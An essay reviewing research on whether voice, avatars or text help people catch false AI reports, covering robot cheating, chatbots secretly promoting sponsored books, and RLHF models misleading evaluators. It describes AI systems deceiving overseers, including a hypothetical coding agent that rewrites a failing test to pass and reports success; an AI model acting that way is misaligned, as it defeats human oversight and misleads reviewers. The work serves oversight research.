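Most AI systems that speak have no face. *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making* (Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva, 2024) cites an estimate that Americans had more than 95 million smart speakers in May 2023, and chatbots such as ChatGPT also have voice modes. An evaluator is therefore more likely to hear an AI system's report than to watch an avatar deliver it. People judge whether a human speaker is lying about as well from a transcript as from sound, but a machine's voice could still affect their judgment in several ways.

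Listeners can't reread speech. Suppose the coding agent reports that all its tests passed and, four sentences later, mentions that it could not start the database those tests need. To notice the conflict, a listener has to remember the earlier claim, while a reader can look back at it. This would make listeners worse than readers at telling false reports from true ones (a lower d′), but only when the falsehood can be detected from the words themselves. Researchers could isolate this effect by letting some listeners replay a recording and others hear it only once.

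Tone can make the same sentence sound certain or doubtful. As with an avatar's manner, a voice that always sounds confident would mainly raise c, while a voice that sounds more confident when its reports are false would lower d′. To isolate the effect of tone, a study would need one voice to read the same words in different tones.

A voice also suggests a person, and people may give it the same benefit of the doubt they give others in conversation. That would mainly raise c. Comparing a humanlike voice with a machine-like one tests for this effect, if both voices read the same words with equal confidence. An experiment that compares speech with text changes all three at once.

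### Spoken and written answers

Gaiser and Utz, in *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, tested whether listeners are less sensitive to errors than readers. They ran the same experiment twice, with 399 and then 398 people living in Germany. Some participants read six answers laid out like search results, and others heard Amazon's Alexa voice read the same answers. Three answers were accurate and three contained errors, such as advice to feed a wolf if you meet one. Nothing suggested that the errors were meant to mislead. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how authentic, believable and accurate each answer was.

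The table shows the average ratings. The figures come from the researchers' statistical models and differ slightly from the averages in their text.

| Experiment | Format | Accurate answers | Inaccurate answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Text | 5.73 | 5.16 | 0.57 |
| | Voice | 5.85 | 5.49 | 0.36 |
| Second | Text | 5.75 | 5.25 | 0.50 |
| | Voice | 5.86 | 5.55 | 0.31 |

Hearing the answers made inaccurate ones about 0.3 points more credible and accurate ones only about 0.1 points more. The gap between them shrank by more than a third in both experiments, and Gaiser and Utz had predicted this before running the second. One would expect this if speech made people worse at noticing errors.

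The gap may also have shrunk because the ratings were already close to the top of the scale. Someone who would give an accurate written answer a 7 cannot rate the spoken version higher. If the voice made every answer seem more believable, ratings of inaccurate answers would have had more room to rise, and the gap would have shrunk even if listeners were just as good at telling the answers apart. Gaiser and Utz have published their data, so someone could check this by counting every rating below a cut-off as a judgment that the answer was false and calculating d′ for several cut-offs.

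The experiment also used only six answers. The answer about nosebleeds was always right and the answer about wolves was always wrong, so the result depends on how these six came across in print and in Alexa's voice. The second experiment used the same six, so it could not show whether other answers would give the same result. Lie-detection experiments with only a few speakers have a similar weakness.

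Utz offers two explanations for why people believe spoken answers more. In conversation, people assume that what they hear is true and don't ask for sources. Speech is also harder to process than text, which people can reread to find inconsistencies. The experiments cannot separate these explanations, and people may also expect different things from a search engine and a smart speaker.

One result fits the idea that listeners don't ask for sources. In the first experiment, people found a written answer with no source about as unconvincing as one with a poor source, but leaving out the source did not make a spoken answer less credible. The difference between formats was not significant in the second experiment, although listeners again rated answers with no source at least as highly as answers that named a reputable one. A reviewer who hears an agent say that a test passed may likewise not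 notice that it hasn't pointed to any log.

Rereading should help people most with spotting contradictions. WordDisk's *Before buying a voice assistant for Christmas, you should worry about misinformation*, written by a researcher in this field, describes experiments with answers that contradicted themselves. One answer about appendicitis listed the common symptoms and then stated that about 80% of people do not have the typical ones. People rated such answers as less credible than accurate ones, but still surprisingly credible.

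Some of the extra credibility may come from the conversational format rather than the voice. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* compared answers presented in the style of Alexa, ChatGPT and Wikipedia. People found answers more credible when they listened than when they read, but they also found conversational agents more credible than static text. Social presence, the sense of dealing with someone, statistically accounted for part of the difference between conversational agents and static text. Participants only watched or listened to what appeared to be another person's exchange, so the effect might be stronger when people have the conversation themselves.

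*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* found a similar pattern without any voice. People rated true and false health texts, and in every format they found the true ones more credible. They found false texts more credible when these appeared as a conversation with a language model than as an article. Average credibility across all texts did not differ significantly between these two formats, so the conversational layout seems to have narrowed the gap between true and false. The study tested misinformation, and the chatbot had no motive to deceive. Researchers should therefore compare a speaking assistant with a written chat, because if they compare it with a web page, they could mistake an effect of conversation for an effect of voice.

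### Confident words and confident voices

Most of the evidence on how confidence affects belief in AI answers concerns wording. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) used explanations written in a hedged tone ("might", "perhaps"), a neutral one ("likely") or a confident one ("definitely", "without doubt"). It assigned the tones at random, whether or not the explanation contained an error, so confidence was unrelated to accuracy. The paper cites earlier findings that hedged wording lowers trust and confident wording raises it, even when the answer is wrong.

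*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) raises the same concern but also cites a study in which expressing medium uncertainty increased trust. A speaker who admits some doubt may seem more careful. A deceptive system could therefore gain credibility by hedging as well as by sounding certain.

A voice can make a statement sound more certain than its wording. If the agent writes "The tests probably passed", a speech program might read it as firmly as a plain statement of fact, and the listener could miss the "probably". Researchers could test this using the random assignment in *Critical or Compliant?*, with one synthetic voice reading true and false answers in a firm or a hesitant tone. Comparing two voices is less informative because they usually also differ in speed, pitch and clarity.

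### Humanlike and machine-like voices

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that changed an AI's voice but kept its words the same. It asked 81 people to diagnose imaginary patients with help from an AI symptom checker. Sixteen took part at a live event, and the rest came from the researchers' extended personal networks. About 85% were under 35.

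Each participant read eight short descriptions of symptoms. For each one, they chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recommendation of two or three sentences in German, with no text on the screen, before choosing a diagnosis and rating their confidence again. The recommendation agreed with the participant's first choice in four cases and favoured another diagnosis in the other four. Participants believed the recommendations came from an AI, but the researchers had written them in advance.

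A humanlike voice read the recommendations for four of the cases and a machine-like voice read the rest. The humanlike voice was expressive and had audible breaths and hesitations ("ähm", the German "um"). The machine-like voice was flat, with a lowered pitch and a slightly slower pace.

| | AI agreed | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Participants changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
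| Average time to the final choice | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

The small average loss of confidence after disagreement combines two opposite changes. People who kept their diagnosis became less confident by 0.36 points, while those who switched were 0.24 points more confident in their new diagnosis than they had been in their old one. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the large gain in confidence after agreement as confirmation bias, meaning that people gave more weight to advice that supported what they already thought. Similarly, a reviewer who expects a test to pass may become more confident when the agent says it passed, even if the agent offers no evidence.

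The humanlike voice had no significant effect on how often participants changed their diagnosis to follow its advice, on their confidence or on their decision time. They did rate it as more natural, warm and trustworthy.

For changes of diagnosis, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers' model implies that, after disagreement, a typical participant would switch about 45% of the time with the humanlike voice and 42% with the machine-like one. Each voice disagreed with participants 162 times, so the standard error of the difference is roughly

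√(2 × 0.457 × 0.543 ÷ 162) ≈ 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points.

The effect of the humanlike voice could therefore be anywhere from about 7 points fewer switches to 15 points more. This calculation treats every answer as independent, and the range might be somewhat narrower because the same people heard both voices. The result for confidence is more precise. Agreement changed confidence by 0.05 points less with the humanlike voice, with a 95% interval from 0.33 points less to 0.24 points more.

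The voices may also have been a weak test of human likeness. Participants rated both as fairly artificial, and Röthlingshöfer and colleagues note that a real human voice might have had a different effect. Earlier research they cite found that filled pauses, speech rate and pitch affect how confident a speaker sounds. Hesitations such as "ähm" may have made the humanlike voice sound more like a person but less sure of the diagnosis, so the two effects could have cancelled out. Participants rated the voices as equally competent.

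The study also did not test whether people could detect false advice. The recommendations were not deceptive, and the researchers, who had no medical training, did not score any diagnosis as correct. But they based each case on the symptoms that a public dataset lists for one disease, and they published their data. Someone could treat that disease as the right answer and check whether people resisted wrong advice better with one voice than with the other. This would roughly measure how well people tell right advice from wrong, although no doctor has checked the cases.

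In *Talking body*, Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024) varied the voice and the body separately. People watched videos of someone interacting with either a loudspeaker or a humanoid robot. Both the loudspeaker and the robot were shown with voices at four levels of human likeness. The researchers measured trust with questions suited to a person (competence, benevolence and integrity) and questions suited to a device (functionality, helpfulness and reliability).

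Body and voice each changed how humanlike the machine seemed, but neither significantly affected either kind of trust. The voice seemed to shape people's general impressions more than the body did. This supports treating voice itself as a form of embodiment, since a loudspeaker with a humanlike voice may seem more human than it looks. But the experiment measured people's impressions of the machine, not their ability to tell true statements from false ones.

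### Choices people don't attribute to the voice

People may not realise that a voice has influenced them. Dubiel and colleagues asked 101 people to choose between two meals in each of four pairs. For 73 of them, an older synthetic voice described one meal and a more natural voice, produced by a neural network, described the other. The other 28 heard only the older voice. The researchers report that people tended to choose the meals described by the natural voices. When asked what had influenced them, participants ranked how the assistant presented the meals last of seven factors, which included the ingredients.

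The statistical evidence for this preference is weaker than the reported p-value of .033 suggests. The test has a sample size of 146, twice the 73 participants, so it seems to count each person once for the times they chose the natural voice and again for the times they rejected it. The second count adds no information, because someone who chose the natural voice three times must have rejected it once. Counting each person once would halve the test statistic from 10.5 to about 5.3 and leave two degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about .07.

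Human likeness may not have been the cause either. In an earlier listening test with 50 other people, the natural voices were easier to understand and more enjoyable. They also spoke faster, at 150 and 180 words a minute, compared with 100 for the older voice. The choice of meal was a matter of taste, with no false descriptions or wrong answers. A voice might have less influence on an evaluator's decisions, because an evaluator has facts to check.

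People also don't always prefer or trust the more natural voice. Dubiel and colleagues mention a study of virtual characters in which people found an older type of synthetic voice more trustworthy than a neural one. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between how human a voice sounds and how much listeners like it.

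Sound can even suggest a body. In *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents*, Cheng, Bloch and colleagues (2026) had 24 people chat with an invisible agent whose voice sometimes seemed to come from a particular place in the room. In some conversations they also heard it typing or handling objects. Both additions made the agent seem more present, but the typing and handling sounds lowered people's ratings of attention and of how well messages came across, and made a worse social impression. The chats were casual and contained nothing false to detect. But if such sounds do make speech harder to follow, listeners could miss an error even if they don't trust the agent any more than before.

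### Live conversations with language models

The largest experiment on voice and text used live conversations. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Each person used ChatGPT with text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice.

People spent more time with the voice versions, averaging 5.56 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one, compared with 4.35 for text. But text conversations contained more emotion, and people disclosed more about themselves in them. After allowing for time spent, people who typed also became more emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who spoke, though voice lost its advantages with heavy use.

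Fang and colleagues suggest that typing is more private than speaking, especially when others are nearby. Text may also let people imagine whatever voice or personality suits them, while a spoken reply comes with one already. If so, people still tend to treat an AI system as a person when it has no voice.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) gives the instructions for the experiment's two voices. The engaging voice had to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and express its feelings, while the neutral voice had to be formal and keep its emotions in check. These instructions changed the words as well as the tone, so the experiment did not isolate the sound of the voice. Automated classifiers found empathy in 47% of the text version's messages, 43% of the engaging voice's and 29% of the neutral voice's. The experiment also did not ask anyone to detect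 false statements.

Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Future You*, compared text, voice and a realistic avatar in a live system. They divided 92 people between these three formats and a control group that talked to a neutral voice chatbot. People in the three format groups talked for about seven minutes with an AI version of their possible self decades later. The formats did not differ significantly in how persuasive or engaging people found the conversation. With only about 23 people in each group, the experiment could have detected only large differences, and it did not test whether people noticed false statements.

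The format did affect what people talked about. Career planning was the main theme in text conversations, at 53%, while people using the voice or avatar engaged in more personal reflection. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, too, people made fewer factual queries and more small talk with the engaging voice than with text. An evaluator who questions a system aloud might therefore ask for fewer checkable facts and have less evidence for catching a lie. Researchers would miss this effect if they played recorded answers to every participant, and they could not separate it from the effect of the voice if they used only live conversations.

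## When people suspect a machine of lying or cheating

If an AI agent reports that a test passed and a reviewer finds in the log that it failed, the reviewer can attribute the false report to a fault, an oversight or an attempt to deceive. A fault needs to be repaired, but an agent that deceives may also have covered up other false reports. According to Levine's truth-default theory, people seldom think of deception unless something triggers the idea. In the classroom study with the Furhat robot, all the pupils were surprised to learn that the robot had lied, although many of those who saw the anime face had expressed doubts. Those pupils may have doubted what the robot taught without suspecting that it was misleading them on purpose.

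### Willingness to call a machine a liar

People might fail to suspect machines because they think only a person can lie. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) tested this with a short story about Ken, a hotel receptionist who was either an experienced employee or an advanced robot. Kneer recruited 399 people online and analysed the answers of 333. In the story, a guest asks for the manager, and Ken replies that she is not in the hotel, although he thinks she is in her office and does not want to be disturbed. In one version she is in her office. In the other she has gone out without Ken's knowledge, so his answer is true by accident.

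The table shows how many readers thought Ken had lied and how many thought he had intended to deceive the guest. The figures for intention come from Kneer's regression coefficients.

| Ken's statement | Ken | Lied | Intended to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Human | 92% | 83% |
| | Robot | 92% | 85% |
| True by accident | Human | 75% | 97% |
| | Robot | 64% | 78% |

When the statement was false, readers judged the robot almost exactly as they judged the human. When it happened to be true, they were clearly more reluctant to see an intention to deceive in the robot than in the human. They blamed the two about equally.

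Kneer's readers did not have to detect anything, because the story tells them what Ken thinks. The experiment shows that people will call a machine a liar once they know it thought its own statement was false, which an evaluator has to find out.

People seem slightly more reluctant to see intent in a machine when they must judge it from the machine's behaviour. In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (Ullman, Leite and colleagues, 2014), 179 people watched videos of the board game Battleship, in which players call out shots at ships they cannot see. A human or a humanoid robot either played fairly or cheated by moving a ship out of the line of fire and calling the shot a miss. Cheating lowered trust by about the same amount for both (3.5 points for the human and 3.3 for the robot, on a seven-point scale). It raised ratings of intentionality by 0.8 points for the human and 0.4 for the robot, though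 that difference could be due to chance (p = .09).

### A robot that changes its hand

In 2010, Elaine Short, Justin Hart and colleagues at Yale University compared cheating by hand gesture with cheating only in words. They had 73 students play rock-paper-scissors against Nico, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden researcher. The game had three versions of 20 rounds each, according to Hart in *Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*. In the first, Nico played fairly. In the second, it declared itself the winner of three rounds that it had lost or tied. In the third, it also changed its hand to the winning gesture in three such rounds, for example from rock to scissors when the student had shown paper.

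Students thought the robot was malfunctioning when it made false declarations, but cheating when it changed its hand. *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a systematic review by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi of deception experiments in human-robot interaction (HRI), reports that students who heard only the false declarations tended to blame a programming flaw or suppose that the robot had misclassified a gesture. Those who saw the hand change said the robot wanted to win and took steps to do so. They also used more active verbs to describe it, which the researchers took as a sign that students thought it acted intentionally.

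Students could easily catch the falsehood in both versions because they could see both hands, but their explanations for it differed between versions. The experiment is therefore more about suspicion than detection.

The robot's luck cannot account for the difference. Suppose that a fault strikes in random rounds and makes the robot switch to one of the other two gestures at random. The robot is equally likely to have been winning, losing or tying, and a switch can produce a win only from a loss or a tie, so the chance that it does so is

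⅓ × ½ + ⅓ × ½ = ⅓.

The chance that three random faults in a row all give the robot a win is 1 in 27. The chance is the same if the fault makes the robot announce a wrong result at random, so three errors in its favour are equally suspicious whether they come from its hand or its voice. Yet students were suspicious only when the errors came from its hand.

A likely reason is that a robot that switches from rock to scissors in answer to paper must have registered that it was losing. If it only declares victory, it may have made an honest mistake in reading the student's hand. Short and colleagues put more weight on motive, and concluded that cheating implied a desire to win.

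A later experiment from the same laboratory suggests that motive does matter. In *Evidence that Robots Trigger a Cheating Detector in Humans*, Litoiu, Ullman and colleagues (2015) had a robot change its hand to win, to lose, or to turn a win or a loss into a tie. People were more likely to see the robot as an agent, something that acts on its own intentions, when it cheated to win than in any other case. A robot that changes its hand to lose must also have registered the result, so showing that it knows the result is not enough to produce the effect. Self-interest does not fully explain the effect either, because a robot that turns a loss into a tie also gains something, though perhaps too little to attract much notice.

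### Why cheating to win stands out

Litoiu and colleagues thought that people have an evolved "cheating detector", which protects them from exploitation and makes them quick to see an agent behind an unfair act. Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020) suggested two other explanations in *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*. People tend to blame bad outcomes on something outside themselves, so a player who loses unfairly may look for a culprit. Or cheating may stand out because it breaks a social norm. Dropping litter in the street, for example, seems more like a choice than putting it in a bin as everyone does.

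Yasuda and colleagues tested the last explanation with 80 people, who each played 30 rounds against a small humanoid robot. Twice when it lost, the robot changed its hand to win, swore, told the player they were bad at the game, or (in the control group) said it needed to stretch its hand. Cheating, swearing and insults provoked more emotion than stretching. Swearing and insults mostly amused people, while cheating produced more anger, confusion and surprise.

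Players also talked more to the robot when it cheated. On average, the two rounds with cheating accounted for 35% of everything they said during the game, compared with 15% for the two rounds with insults, 10% for swearing and 7% for stretching. In written answers afterwards, players described the cheating robot as an agent significantly more often than the robot that stretched. One player complained of the cheating robot's "unreadable expression and smug attitude".

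These results are evidence against the idea that breaking any norm has the same effect as cheating, but they don't rule it out. The written answers did not differ significantly between cheating and the other two offences, and each group had only 20 people. The robot also repeated its curse or insult word for word, which may have made it seem more mechanical the second time.

Whichever explanation is right, the experiments suggest that a body can help people detect cheating. Once the robot has shown its move with its hand, anyone watching can see it change that move. The change also reveals what the robot knew and what it stood to gain.

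But every player in these experiments faced a robot with a body, and a picture on a screen that flipped from rock to scissors might have aroused just as much suspicion. Also, no robot changed its hand because of a real fault, so we can't tell whether players were distinguishing cheating from accidents (a higher d′) or would have accused any robot whose hand moved at the wrong moment (a lower c).

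### Do people usually take spoken deception for error?

Esposito and colleagues reviewed 16 studies with 2,663 participants in total. One of the review's findings is that people see physical cheating as deliberate and verbal cheating as a design flaw, and Esposito and colleagues repeat this contrast in general terms in *RoboLeaks*. In both papers, the evidence for it is the experiment with Nico. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence across all the studies as low to moderate, and they did not pool the results because the studies measured such different things.

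Some other studies fit the contrast. In one, 24 students played a whack-a-mole game in which the robot sometimes misreported who had won, to share out the victories. The students struggled to tell when it did this. Those who grew more suspicious also agreed more strongly that the robot was malfunctioning, so it is unclear whether they suspected deceit. In a driving simulation, a robot lied about the presence of police. Participants who complied with its request said they thought it knew more about the situation than they did, and trust fell once they learned of the lie.

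Other studies fit this pattern less well. In one, a robot denied its own mistake and blamed its human partner. The 14 adults in the study rated it as less trustworthy, kind and responsible when it did this, and gave it fewer tokens in a game of trust, even though it deceived them only in words. However, a person falsely blamed for a mistake is well placed to know that the accusation is wrong, and can easily see why the robot might make it.

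A robot's movement can also mislead people. In several experiments, a robot headed towards one target before turning to another. The most effective path exaggerated the feint by going close to the false target first, although people learned to see through it over repeated trials. A body therefore exposes only some deceptive acts. Nico switched its gesture after the student had seen the first one, but people watching a feint see nothing wrong until the robot turns.

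The clearest counterexample involves two robots that look like desk lamps and cannot speak. In *Scammed By Robots*, by Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel, 48 people bet chocolate coins on which of three shuffled cards was the ace. One lamp was the dealer and played against them. The other advised them by pressing a button, and its advice was right for nine rounds. In the tenth, a double-or-nothing bet, it advised half the participants to pick the wrong card, and they lost everything. The two lamps then turned to each other and bobbed up and down as if celebrating.

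Of the 24 people who lost their coins this way, 18 talked about the robots' intentions in interviews afterwards. Sixteen said the robots had worked together to deceive them, and two called the false advice a mistake. In the other group, where the advice was always right, nobody mentioned intentions. So people can suspect a machine of giving a false recommendation deliberately, even if it doesn't look human.

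Like Nico's changed hand, the lamps' behaviour nonetheless showed signs of both knowledge and intent. Nine correct answers suggested that the adviser knew where the ace was, and the celebration suggested that it wanted the player to lose. Heimann Saadon and colleagues did not test a wrong recommendation without the celebration, so the movement may explain much of the suspicion. The suspicion also came too late to help. Only one of the 24 had tested the adviser's recommendations during the game.

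### Pepper and Alexa

All these robots had bodies of some kind, so these studies cannot show whether people would be more or less suspicious of a machine without one. In *Robots Playing Fair?* (Biswas and Murray, 2025), 71 people played rock-paper-scissors with Pepper, a humanoid robot, or with Amazon's Alexa, and answered questions about trust, enjoyment and perceived cheating. People trusted Pepper significantly more and felt more strongly that the game was fair. Winning or losing did not significantly affect their trust.

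Biswas and Murray attribute the sense of fairness to Pepper's visible actions, which made its play more transparent. That is plausible, since someone who plays against a voice can't see which gesture it chose and must rely on what it says. If so, greater trust in the robot was partly justified, because a player could check its moves. But people may also have trusted Pepper for its friendly, humanlike appearance, in which case they would have trusted it just as much if it had cheated. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to have both machines cheat in some rounds and play fairly in others, and ask players to judge each round.

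The escape-room experiment by Reig and colleagues suggests the opposite about suspicion, since people were more inclined to think that a voice had made mistakes than that a robot had. A body may thus reassure people while a machine behaves well and make them more likely to think it acted on purpose when it behaves badly. Both effects would help an evaluator if they depended on how the machine actually behaved, but neither experiment was designed to test whether they do.

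### Whom people suspect

People can also suspect someone other than the machine. Of the three robots in the stories by Rosero and colleagues, readers rated the cleaning robot the most deceptive and approved of its behaviour least. When asked whether anyone else had been deceptive, they often named other parties, and Rosero and colleagues conclude that people attribute this kind of deception more to a robot's designers than to the robot. People can also recognise deception without objecting to it. Readers found the lie to Maria and the shop robot's pretended soreness about equally deceptive, but generally approved only of the lie.

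Kneer's readers blamed the robot about as much as the human, but he asked them only about Ken. A hidden camera also suggests that an owner wanted the recordings, while a receptionist's lie looks like the receptionist's own decision. It is sensible for evaluators to look past the machine when a developer has built in the deception. Doing so could mislead them when a system has learned to give false reports through training that nobody intended to have that effect, because they would be looking for a dishonest designer who doesn't exist.

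### Acts in view and statements out of view

Suppose a household robot breaks a cup. If its owner sees it push the pieces under a cupboard, the owner will probably suspect concealment, because the robot's movements show that it registered the damage. If the robot later says it never touched the cup, the owner may conclude that its sensors missed the accident. Both are attempts to hide the accident, but the statement doesn't show whether the robot knew about it. An owner who has often watched the robot work honestly may be even less inclined to doubt what it says.

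An avatar that reads out a coding agent's report has a face but does none of the coding with its body. The equivalent of Nico changing its hand would be the agent running a test, seeing it fail and rewriting the test so that it passes. Those steps show what the agent knew and why it rewrote the test, but they appear only in the log and not on the avatar's face.

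## Overseeing AI through text, voice or an avatar

People already have trouble recognising false AI output in plain text. Any harm from a voice or a face would add to this difficulty, so plain text is the baseline for comparing interfaces.

### Detecting deception in text

The closest thing to a standard lie-detection experiment with AI speakers is a game that visitors played at an Italian science festival. In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), each player questioned two agents about a fictional crime, such as an offensive email sent from the festival's account. Both agents ran on the same language model, but one was allowed to lie and the other had to answer truthfully. After asking each agent at most four questions, the player had to shut off the liar.

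Players chose correctly in 235 of 415 sessions, or 56.6%. When a judge picks the liar from a pair, d′ is the square root of two times z of the proportion correct:

d′ = √2 × z(0.566) ≈ 0.24

This equals the mean accuracy Bond and DePaulo found for people judging human strangers. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 52% to 61%, so the exact match is partly luck, but the result suggests that lies by AI are roughly as hard to spot as lies by humans.

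The agents' replies contained signs of deception. The deceptive agent answered with a question three times as often as the truthful one, and it hedged in 30% of its replies, compared with 17%. A simple statistical classifier that used such features identified the deceptive agent 75.6% of the time. Players who asked about specific facts did no better than the rest, and Candussio and colleagues suspect that players focused on the agents' claims and missed the signs in their phrasing. The classifier was trained on one model and three stories, though, and another model might lie without evasive phrasing. The game could also read the replies aloud, but the researchers did not compare players who listened with players who only read.

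People notice much less when nobody has asked them to look for deception. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book, most of them with help from a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When they told the chatbot to promote those books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% of people who used an ordinary search page. Only 22.3% said afterwards that they had noticed any bias, and this fell to 14.6% when the researchers also told the chatbot to hide its aim.

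Some of those reports were probably guesses. The published figures imply that about 10% of people reported bias even when the chatbot described every book neutrally and only listed the sponsored ones first. But most people who noticed the active promotion could name the right books, so detection failed mainly because people never became suspicious, as Levine's truth-default theory predicts. The chatbot was also less persuasive when it hid its aim, getting only 40.7% of people to choose a sponsored book.

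### Credulity and discrimination in text

Experiments with arguments for both right and wrong answers can separate a change in bias from a change in skill. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people take a quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some worked alone. Others chatted with either a person paid to persuade them or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others, as the paid persuaders did. In the table, rejecting false advice counts as a hit and rejecting true advice as a false alarm.

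| Partner | Correct when the advice was true | Correct when the advice was false | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% | 1.06 | 0 |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 1.09 | 0.23 |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% | 1.06 | 0.40 |

The values of d′ are high because people knew many of the answers, so they do not measure skill at spotting liars. People leaned towards whatever their partner argued, and leaned further with Claude. But d′ barely changes from row to row, which means that talking to a partner made people neither better nor worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, and partly different questions, d′ was about 1.2 with the model and 1.4 without it, so talking to a model may make people somewhat worse at this.

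People also became more discerning with practice. The rate at which they followed Claude's false advice fell by about 1.6 percentage points per quiz question, with no reliable decline in how often they followed its true advice. An evaluator who reads many reports from one system might improve in the same way if they discover some of the falsehoods.

An AI's false verdict can mislead people more when it comes with an explanation. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with GPT-3, a much older model, in which 1,192 people gave 23,840 ratings of headlines and trivia. The AI system called each statement true or false, and half of its verdicts were deceptive. Adding an explanation to a deceptive verdict raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points on a five-point scale and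 lowered belief in true headlines by a further 0.72. Explanations were less persuasive for false headlines when their conclusions did not follow from their premises, so readers did notice some flaws in the reasoning.

Studies like this need carefully checked ground truth. In one of their printed trivia examples, Danry and colleagues count "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. The results for headlines do not depend on this item, but it shows how easily researchers can label a correct answer as deceptive.

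Training can unintentionally make wrong answers harder to recognise. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers adjust a model to produce output that people, or a program imitating them, rate highly. They used small models from that period. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten programming students had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after this training.

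| Task and training signal | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Rise in approval of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general user preferences | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% | 14.3 points |

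The training barely improved the answers. If evaluators had merely become more credulous, they would have approved more right answers as well as more wrong ones. The published figures allow a check. Approvals consist of right answers approved plus wrong answers approved, while errors consist of right answers rejected plus wrong answers approved. Subtracting one from the other gives

approvals − errors = 2 × (right answers approved) − (all right answers)

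If the share of right answers stayed constant, the share of answers that were both right and approved changed by half the difference between the rise in approval and the rise in evaluators' errors. This change was −4.8 points for the first row, +1.0 for the second and about zero for the third. Evaluators approved many more wrong answers and hardly any more right ones, so they became worse at telling the two apart.

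On the programming task, evaluators spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the training, but the wrong programs now tended to pass their tests. Wen and colleagues did not show that the model knew its answers were wrong, so this may not be deception in the strict sense. The effect on a reviewer is the same, though, and training on approval could shape a voice or a face in the same way.

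### How AI liars differ from human ones

Findings from human lie detection apply best to AI when they concern the people who judge honesty, because AI's evaluators are still human. They tend to believe what they hear and mistake a competent manner for honesty, and when lies are rare, most of their accusations are false. Findings about liars apply less well because they depend on how lying affects a person.

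Leakage depends on fear, guilt or mental strain, which a language model need not show. Its face may not even be connected to the system that produced the lie. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) describes an avatar whose mouth movements and expressions are based on simple properties of a voice assistant's sound, such as its loudness. The software that moves the face has no access to the assistant's reasoning and does not recognise its words. If such a face looks relieved, the expression gives a viewer no information about honesty beyond what was already in the sound.

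Developers can also choose how a voice sounds separately from what it says. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of telephone scams, researchers had human speakers and synthetic voices deliver identical scripts, and adjusted the urgency, pauses and stumbles in the synthetic versions. A hesitation in such a voice reflects a setting that someone chose.

A language model can also easily invent details, so the rule of judging only by detail may fail. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* that a language model was better than people at rewriting lies so that an automated detector classified them as truths. A reviewer should therefore not assume that a detailed report is honest. But each detail gives the reviewer something to check. For example, "All 212 tests passed in 41 seconds"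 is easier to refute from a log than "The tests look fine".

Some of the differences favour the evaluator. Judges in the classic experiments saw a stranger for under a minute, while a reviewer may receive hundreds of reports from one model and learn how it usually behaves, at least until the next update. A reviewer can also put the same question to several fresh copies of the system, which cannot communicate unless someone connects them. And software can record everything an agent does, which is not possible with a human suspect.

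### Text first, a plain voice or a non-human face

A reviewer could read the transcript and record a verdict before listening to the voice, so that tone and expression could not influence it. Text can also be reread, which Albrecht and colleagues list as an advantage of the written version of their system. If the results for human speakers also apply to AI, readers might be two or three percentage points more accurate than people who watch and listen, though nobody seems to have tested reading before listening with AI statements. The reading would take about a minute. If an organisation also recorded a second verdict after the voice had played, it could measure whether the voice made its reviewers less accurate.

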